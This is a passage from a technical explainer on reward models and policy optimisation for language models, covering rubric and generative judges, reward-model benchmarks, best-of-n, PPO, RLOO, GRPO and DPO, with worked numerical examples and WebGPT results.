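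Researchers have also proposed replacing Bradley–Terry altogether. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which an ordinary binary classifier can also learn to do. It compares the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models.

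### Written judgements and rubrics

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or picking a winner, unlike a reward model that outputs only a number. In the simplest version, a developer prompts an existing model to compare two answers, explain its choice and end with a verdict. The order of the answers can influence the verdict, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, presents each pair in both orders and averages the results.

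Developers can also train the judge on comparisons. They sample several written judgements of the same pair and use reinforcement learning to make the better ones more likely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge built from a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The judge scores each answer for helpfulness, then chooses the better one. A correct choice adds 4 points to the reward, and a verdict the software cannot read subtracts 8. The reward also falls as the scores move away from the reference ratings. In 78% of cases, the judge chose the same answer in every sampled judgement, so a reward based only on the choice would have been the same for all of them and given no basis for favouring the better ones.

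Generative reward models seem to improve more with size than scalar reward models, which output only a number. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the scalar models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little up to 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

Rubrics divide the judgement into separate checks. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met:

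reward = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

Here v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) uses this form. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tells the model that writes the rubrics to make each criterion specific to the prompt, with a clear pass or fail, and to avoid vague words such as "good".

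For a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, a rubric might give 0.5 for naming Rayleigh scattering, 0.3 for explaining that blue light scatters more than red and 0.2 for using one sentence. A two-sentence answer that only names Rayleigh scattering earns 0.5. A one-sentence answer that gives the explanation without the name also earns 0.5, though most readers would find it more useful.

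In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a method from educational testing. They treat the pattern of passes and fails as evidence about overall quality instead of adding up fixed points. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, their method scored 1.7 points higher than the standard one.

The quality of the rubric matters more than how the points are combined. *RubricBench* (2026), which has 1,147 comparisons, found an accuracy gap of 27% between rubrics written by models and rubrics written by people. Rubrics also suit some tasks better than others. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the scalar reward model Skywork averaged 90.3 on three general benchmarks, while the paper's rubric method averaged 87.2 and its judge scored 87.0 without rubrics. On instructions with precise constraints, however, the rubric method scored 81.9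 and Skywork 64.1.

Training against rubrics is cheap to try. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge for a 50-step run cost about $12, and the average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This was not an independent test, because the researchers also used those prompts to choose which version of the policy to keep. The same judge model provided both the reward and these scores, a kind of evaluation that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls circular because the policy may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. A check with a different judge was inconclusive.

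### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its items cover topics including chat, reasoning and safety, and each has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. High scores soon stopped being informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF.

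RM-Bench tests whether a reward model puts substance above style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes each item as pairing a strong answer that contains a deliberate error with a weaker answer that is more polished in presentation.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score with two answers. The items cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the gap between a reward model's scores for right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between its scores for different right answers.

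Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. In mid-2025, the best average score was 84.1, from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters that outputs a single score for each response. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5 but beat the Skywork model on mathematics, 90 to 78.

Benchmarks from 2026 cover narrower uses. Besides *LegalRewardBench*, they include *Personalized RewardBench*, on the preferences of individual users, and *PRMB*, on long counselling conversations. *PRMB* was slightly better than RewardBench 2 at predicting how reward models would rank in best-of-n on counselling, with a rank correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.63. The reported significance levels imply that only about nine reward models were compared, so this difference may be due to chance.

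### Accuracy and usefulness in training

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question on seven other benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

For PPO, a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 was only weakly linked to the performance of the policy trained with it. One 8-billion-parameter policy was trained against 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO, which uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward, reached 60.3. Suitable reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result as DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models led to much worse results because they had been built from a different language model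 than the policy or trained on different prompts.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer the explanation that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs clear differences between the scores of answers that the policy is likely to give. They measure these differences by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the cube root of 1 / variance.

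If a policy gives a good answer 20% of the time, a fair one 30% and a poor one 50%, and a reward model scores these answers 1, 0 and −1, the scores have a variance of 0.61. A second reward model might score them 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and give −1 only to gibberish that the policy almost never writes. It also ranks every answer correctly, but the variance of its scores is 10,000 times smaller, and the lower bound on training time is about 22 times as high.

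To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained other reward models on its judgements, varying how many of the comparisons came from the policy's own answers. They also made a version of ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together but still in the same order. Some of the models had these properties:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
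|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with a measure combining variance and accuracy was 0.94.

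The negative correlation arises partly because the squeezed model was included, and Razin and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in general. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned models and could then fall. In best-of-n, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice, which fits the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found there.

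Generative reward models can also reach correct verdicts through bad reasoning. *R-Align* found a correlation of only 0.37 between the models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the quality of the policies trained against them. The correlation was 0.95 for a stricter score that also required sound reasons for the verdict. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) likewise found that more accurate rubric-based rewards did not necessarily produce better policies.

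The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, and none of the reward models was best for every policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to follow the training recipe of a benchmark's top reward model within their own setup, rather than simply download the model.

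## How a policy is optimised against a reward model

A reward model only scores answers. Developers can use its scores to choose among a policy's answers or to train the policy to write higher-scoring ones. In both cases, they want high scores from a policy that stays fairly close to the reference policy.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, the usual objective is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

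Here r is the reward model's score, and the average is over answers y drawn from the policy π. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the answers varied and stops the policy from moving to kinds of answer on which the reward model's scores are no longer valid. In their experiments on style, the penalty was also part of the task: labellers judged whether a continuation was positive or descriptive, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

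In the earlier example, demonstrators gave a good answer 20% of the time, a fair one 30% and a poor one 50%, and a perfect clone copied those rates. If that clone is the reference policy and the reward model scores the answers 2, 1 and 0, the clone has an average reward of 0.7 and no divergence, so J = 0.7. A policy that always gives the good answer has a reward of 2 but a divergence of ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61 nats, so at β = 1 its J is 0.39. The policy that maximises J lies between the two.

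Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. Writing the average and the divergence as one sum over all possible answers gives

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r = β log exp(r / β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the inner denominator don't add up to 1 over all answers. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

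π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

The optimal probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, the three products are 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. They add up to 2.79, so the good answer's probability is 1.48 / 2.79, or 53%.

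| Policy | Good | Fair | Poor | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best-of-4 | 59% | 35% | 6% | 1.53 | 0.56 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Always the good answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.61 |

The optimal policy depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt does not change it. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. An answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference policy must score 13.8β higher to become equally likely, and an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero.

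Maximising J is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also show in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Behaviour cloning minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the demonstrators' answers instead of the policy's. The direction matters when the policy can't match its target exactly. Cloning spreads probability to cover everything people wrote. Reward optimisation penalises the policy only slightly for leaving out some good answers, but heavily for giving answers that are rare under π*.

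Nobody can compute π* directly for answers of realistic length, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁸¹ answers of 100 tokens. The methods below approximate π* instead.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, best-of-4 returns the poor answer only if all four draws are poor, which happens 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time. All four draws are poor or fair 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Best-of-4 therefore returns the fair answer 41% − 6% = 35% of the time and the good one 59%.

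Researchers usually calculate the divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The derivation ranks each answer from 0 to 1 by the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has a probability density of nuⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1) / n.

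| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate over a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

The last column comes from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the win rate is at most n / (n + 1). The reward model's scores determine which response wins, so people may prefer the best-of-n responses less strongly than the win rate suggests.

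Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It approaches the exact value as the probability of every possible answer approaches zero, because the n draws are then almost certain to differ. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats.

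Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. If there are only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. For the three-answer example at n = 4, the true value is 0.56 and the formula gives 0.64.

Best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. The optimal policy with a divergence of 0.56 nats, which corresponds to a β of about 0.72, has an average reward of 1.55, compared with 1.53 for best-of-4. But best-of-4 gives the poor answer less often than the optimal policy, 6% of the time compared with 10%, and gives fair answers more often. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures, including KL divergence in the opposite direction, where the limit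 is n − 1 − log n. This limit is as high as 59 nats at n = 64 because best-of-64 almost never returns a low-scoring answer.

The main drawback is that large changes to the policy require many samples. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats of divergence, so reaching the 12 nats at which WebGPT stopped reinforcement learning would take about 440,000 answers per question. Best-of-n still did better than PPO in WebGPT, so a larger divergence does not in itself make a policy better. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing among n continuations one block of tokens at a time generally gives a similar trade-off with a tenth of the n.

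### PPO

Training the policy itself would avoid the need to sample many answers for every user. However, the weights affect the reward only through the sampled tokens, and sampling is a discrete choice, so the reward cannot be differentiated with respect to the weights in the ordinary way. Policy-gradient methods solve this by sampling answers and changing each answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Averaged over many samples, these changes raise the expected reward.

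Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed the best-known of these methods, PPO, for simulated robots and Atari games. With a language model, each round starts with the policy answering a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer. The software then compares the probability of every token under the current policy with its probability under the reference policy and subtracts a penalty:

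penalty at token t = β × [log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

The last token also receives the reward model's score, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. Suppose a three-token answer scores 1.2 and β is 0.1:

| Token | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.07 |
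| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 + 0.02 = 1.22 |

The third token has become less likely than it was under the reference policy, so its penalty is negative and adds to the reward. The total penalty for an answer, averaged over many answers from the policy, is β times the KL divergence.

A reward of 1.2 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore trains another large network, the value network, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Developers often initialise it from the reward model, as in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. If the value network predicted 0.8 just before the third token, that token's advantage is 1.22 − 0.8 = 0.42, and training makes the token more probable.

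An answer's advantage changes as the policy improves. In the three-answer example without the penalty, the fair answer starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and gains probability. Once the average reward has risen to 1.35, its advantage is −0.35 and it loses probability. With the penalty included and β = 1, training has a stopping point at the optimum, where the reward minus the penalty is 1.03 for all three answers, so none has an advantage over the others.

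Generating answers is slow, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and further updates on old data can push it too far. Schulman and colleagues limit this by clipping. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the software sampled it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises

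min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, for a token sampled at a probability of 0.40, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.48 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.32 if it is negative. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped value, so later updates can still correct it.

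Clipping limits how much the policy changes within one round, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the reference policy over all rounds. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues report an average score of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any penalty on the size of updates. Scores were scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

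PPO can work with a reward model trained on a moderate number of judgements. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a sentiment classifier that stood in for human labellers. Training the policy on a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training the policy on the classifier directly.

### RLOO and GRPO

PPO's precautions against noisy, oversized updates may be unnecessary for language models. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy trained by SFT already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, unlike a robot controller that starts from random weights. In their experiments, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

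They also varied how PPO calculates the advantage. The standard method can blend actual rewards with the value network's predictions, which reduces noise but introduces bias if the predictions are wrong. The more they relied on the predictions, the lower the reward the policy reached.

They therefore went back to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole answer as one action. Their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, which removes the need for a value network.

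Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value network: it is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the last one.

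Suppose four answers to a prompt have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0:

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

When the reward scores only the finished answer, every token in that answer has the same advantage, so neither method can identify which sentence made the answer good or bad. If all the answers to a prompt have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about quality from that prompt. Lambert notes that developers often sample far more answers per prompt for GRPO than for PPO, because GRPO calculates an answer's advantage entirely by comparing it with the rest of its group.

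GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but usually subtracts the KL penalty from the objective separately, instead of including it in the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages independent of the scale of the rewards. If the four rewards were 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0, the RLOO advantages would be 100 times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same. This may help with reward models whose scores lie close together, which slowed training in the experiments of Razin and colleagues. But it also means that trivial differences in reward between equally good answers produce full-sized updates. And because the rescaling differs from prompt to prompt, β no longer sets a fixed trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so the optimum of GRPO's objective is not exactly π*.

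Ahmadian and colleagues tested the simpler methods on Reddit summaries and a public dataset of Anthropic dialogues, using Pythia and Llama models. A basic policy-gradient method beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model. PPO is sensitive to its settings, so some of the gap may come from tuning, but the results are still good evidence that a value network isn't essential. GRPO also works at a much larger scale. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and improving benchmark results, especially where SFT data were scarce.

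### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The formula still contains Z(x), which nobody can compute. But Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. They then replaced π* with the policy being trained and put the result into the usual loss for a reward model:

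L = log(1 + exp(s(worse) − s(better))), where s(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The policy now acts as its own reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives scores of 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03. These are the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with 1.03 subtracted from each, so they predict the same preferences.

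DPO training looks much like SFT. Software runs both answers of a recorded comparison through the policy and the reference policy, computes the loss and adjusts the weights, without generating any text. Each update pushes up the log-probability of the better answer and pushes down that of the worse one. The push is stronger the more wrong the current scores are. At the start, both answers score zero, so the predicted preference is 50% and the push is half its maximum. Once the better answer scores 3 points higher, the push falls to about 5% of the maximum. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

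Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method can reach the same policy when the reward model and the policy's implicit scores can represent the same functions, the policies can represent the optimum, and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, comparisons cover only a few of the possible answers, and DPO does little to constrain the policy on the rest.

Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference policy gives A and B 50% each and never gives C, and the only recorded comparison prefers A to B. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B has zero probability and A has some, however much of the rest goes to C. The objective J would rule C out, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives C some probability. Real models share weights between answers, which makes such extreme results less likely, but the example shows why DPO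 depends on comparisons that cover the answers its policy might give.

If the compared answers came from other models, developers can reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred answers, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue. They can also run DPO online, sampling new pairs from the current policy and having people or a reward model judge them. The pairs then better match the answers the policy produces, but developers again have to sample and score answers during training.

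Experiments comparing DPO with PPO have had mixed results. In writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods optimise the same objective, so PPO was optimising it less well. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time.

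For dialogue, *Direct Preference Optimization* had no good PPO model to compare with. It tested a public one with various prompts and sampling temperatures, but that model never did better than Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model on which the DPO policy was built. It therefore used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well. Zeng and colleagues later compared PPO and DPO more directly on the same family of dialogues, also with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties, so PPO's win rate was 56% with ties counted as half a win. These results suggest that DPO is easier to get working, while a well-tuned PPO can do better on dialogue.

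### SFT on best-of-n outputs

Another option is to draw n answers to each prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest and train the policy on it with the ordinary SFT loss. Many papers call this rejection sampling, a name others use for best-of-n without any training. Lambert recommends 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0 so that they differ. Meta used the method for Llama 2.

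Training on best-of-n answers is filtered SFT with the reward model as the filter, so it combines cloning and reward modelling. In the three-answer example, a perfect clone of best-of-4 gives the good answer 59% of the time with a single draw. The training has no KL penalty, but n limits how far the policy drifts. A perfect clone has the same KL divergence from the starting policy as best-of-n, so one round with n = 16 can move the policy by at most 1.84 nats.

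Repeating the process multiplies the effect. If the clone of best-of-4 becomes the new starting policy, choosing the best of four of its answers is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 answers from the original policy, and the good answer's share rises to 97%. Three rounds of best-of-4 match best-of-64 with only 12 sampled answers per prompt. Real training falls short of this because the clone is imperfect and each round also copies any answers that the reward model overrates.

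SFT on best-of-n outputs discards most of the information the reward model provides. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and 0, SFT trains the policy only to imitate the top one. RLOO uses all four scores and lowers the probability of the two worst answers. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which repeatedly applies SFT to the best samples. RLOO had higher win rates on every dataset and model, and was more robust to noise in the reward. SFT on best-of-n outputs remains attractive because developers can use their existing SFT tools.

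### Costs and current use

| Method | Large models needed during training | Answers sampled for training | Cost of each answer in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None beyond the reward model | None | n answers and n scores |
| SFT on best-of-n outputs | Policy; reward model for scoring beforehand | n per prompt in each round | One answer |
| PPO | Policy, reference policy, reward model, value network | One or more per prompt, throughout | One answer |
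| RLOO and GRPO | Policy, reference policy, reward model | Several per prompt, throughout | One answer |
| DPO | Policy, reference policy | None if the comparisons already exist | One answer |

All of these methods except DPO also need a trained reward model. DPO can save more memory by computing the reference policy's probabilities once, before training.

Best-of-n is the easiest method to set up, but it uses the most compute per question. Ziegler and colleagues sampled 2 million answers in a PPO run. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers for each question, so it passes 2 million extra answers after about 133,000 questions. PPO also needs compute for its updates, but a busy service would soon save that much by generating only one answer per question. Best-of-n makes more sense for experiments, for a small number of valuable questions, and for comparing reward models without training a policy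 each time. A server can generate the n answers in parallel, but the user has to wait until the reward model has scored them all.

Textbooks and published recipes give some indication of which algorithms developers use in 2026. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, early work after ChatGPT used PPO, and researchers then moved towards simpler REINFORCE-style methods that use less memory. GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks, where a program often supplies the reward. Newer variants limit updates differently. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) clips one ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token, and clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) caps the weight of a token's update without dropping the token.

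In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues wrote that PPO was still in use, as were REINFORCE-style methods. They also count DPO as a standard technique, but conclude that reinforcement learning seems necessary to get the most from a model. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm less important than the data, because developers can tune many of these algorithms to suit a given task.

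## Experiments that compare the two on dialogue and question answering

Few experiments treat behaviour cloning (BC) and reward modelling as alternatives. Most start with a policy trained by BC, or by another kind of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and measure how much a reward model improves it. The improved system has therefore been trained on more human data as well as with a different objective. Interpreting the result fairly means considering how much the policy would have improved if the same effort had gone into collecting more demonstrations.

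### Answering questions with a browser

WebGPT comes closest to a direct test, because it reports enough detail to make that estimate. For each question, the model browsed one command at a time. At every step it received a text summary containing the question, its past actions and part of the current page, and it had no other memory of earlier steps. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the passages it had quoted. The team removed links to Reddit and Quora so the model couldn't copy answers from those sites.

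Nakano and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train GPT-3 models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on about 6,200 demonstrations, and trained reward models on most of their 21,500 comparisons. They then optimised the behaviour-cloned policy against the reward model with two methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling with up to 64 answers per question. Each stage used different questions.

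People judged the 175-billion-parameter models as follows. The last column converts each rate into a difference on the reward model's scale.

| Comparison | First system preferred | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against BC | 68% | 0.75 |
| PPO against BC | 58% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-64 against the demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% | 0.80 |

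Drawing 64 answers from the PPO policy instead of the BC policy gave little further benefit.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n beat PPO, although both used the same reward model. Best-of-64 makes 64 attempts, which is useful in itself. Even a sensible web search can lead to a useless page, and with many sessions the reward model can select one that happened to find good material. The reward model's training comparisons came mainly from BC and best-of-n answers, so it may have been harder to exploit by best-of-n than by PPO. Finally, unlike best-of-n, PPO has settings that need tuning.

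They did not test these explanations separately. If the unpredictability of the web accounts for much of the gap, best-of-n should have a smaller advantage in a chatbot that answers from memory. To explain why the combination added so little, they point out that both methods optimise against the same reward model, which PPO in particular can over-optimise. PPO also makes the policy's answers less varied, so 64 samples offer less to choose from.

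Best-of-64 used 64 times as much compute on each answer, which could explain why it won. Nakano and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute per question between a larger model and more samples. Some sampling was generally worthwhile, and the most efficient number of answers to sample grew with the model: 4 at 760 million parameters, 16 at 13 billion and 64 at 175 billion. A larger clone answering once would therefore not have been a better use of the compute. However, they measured quality in this test with a second reward model rather than human judges.

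The BC baseline was reasonably strong. The team tuned its number of training passes and sampling temperature, which closed much of the initial gap between BC and PPO.

The comparison with the demonstrators used the same detailed procedure as the training comparisons, and both sides supplied references. Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues concluded from this that human feedback is essential, though they allow that imitation alone might pass 50% by producing a less noisy policy. On the score scale, best-of-64 is 0.24 above the demonstrators and 0.75 above BC. BC is therefore about 0.51 below the demonstrators, and judges would prefer its answers to theirs about 37% of the time. On this estimate, most of the improvement from the reward model went towards bringing BC up to the demonstrators' level.

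The Reddit result is weaker evidence about training methods. For that test, the team removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors, who were given much shorter instructions. The best earlier system, which used far less compute, had won only 23% of comparisons with Reddit answers. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, because many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers and judges find facts hard to check without references.

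WebGPT also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its best model answered 75% of the questions truthfully and 54% both truthfully and informatively. It outperformed GPT-3 but not people. GPT-3 had no browser, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of looking things up.

### How many demonstrations would match the reward model

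Nakano and colleagues also trained BC policies on portions of the demonstrations. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the policy's score on the second reward model by about 0.13. This result can be used to estimate roughly how many more demonstrations would match the gain from reward modelling.

Matching the 0.75 gain from best-of-64 would take 5.8 doublings of the number of demonstrations, to a total of about 345,000. At 15 minutes each, the added demonstrations would take about 85,000 hours. Matching PPO's gain of 0.32 would take 2.5 doublings, to a total of about 35,000 demonstrations, and about 7,000 extra hours. The comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours.

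If the project had instead spent those 3,600 hours on demonstrations, it would have collected about 14,400 more, for a total of 20,600. That is 1.7 doublings and a gain of 0.22, enough for judges to prefer the clone trained on the larger set to the original about 56% of the time. Best-of-64 achieved 68%, a clear advantage. PPO achieved 58%, which is too close to 56% to show which use of the labellers' time was better.

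These figures are extrapolations and could be badly wrong. The 0.13 comes from datasets of at most about 6,000 demonstrations, and the trend may not continue to 345,000. It also comes from a reward model's scores, while the gains of 0.75 and 0.32 come from human judgements. The equal-hours estimate is safer because it extends the trend by less than two doublings.

Making the behaviour-cloned model larger looks no easier. Doubling its parameters added about 0.09, though the trend was noisier, so a gain of 0.75 would need a model about 300 times as large.

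### Ranked tasks and right-or-wrong tasks

WebGPT's judges compared answers that policies had written. Askell and colleagues asked the narrower question of how well a model can tell a better text from a worse one after each kind of training.

The researchers gave both methods the same pairs of good and bad texts. The imitation model trained only on the good text in each pair, while the preference model learned to score the good text above the bad one. The researchers then ranked new texts by score for the preference model and by average log-probability per token for the imitation model. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

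On three tasks where the texts differed by degree, preference models did much better than models trained by imitation, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. These tasks were to pick the better summary, the most sensible continuation of a description, and the more pleasant of two scenarios. On six other tasks, where an answer was either right or wrong, the two methods performed about equally.

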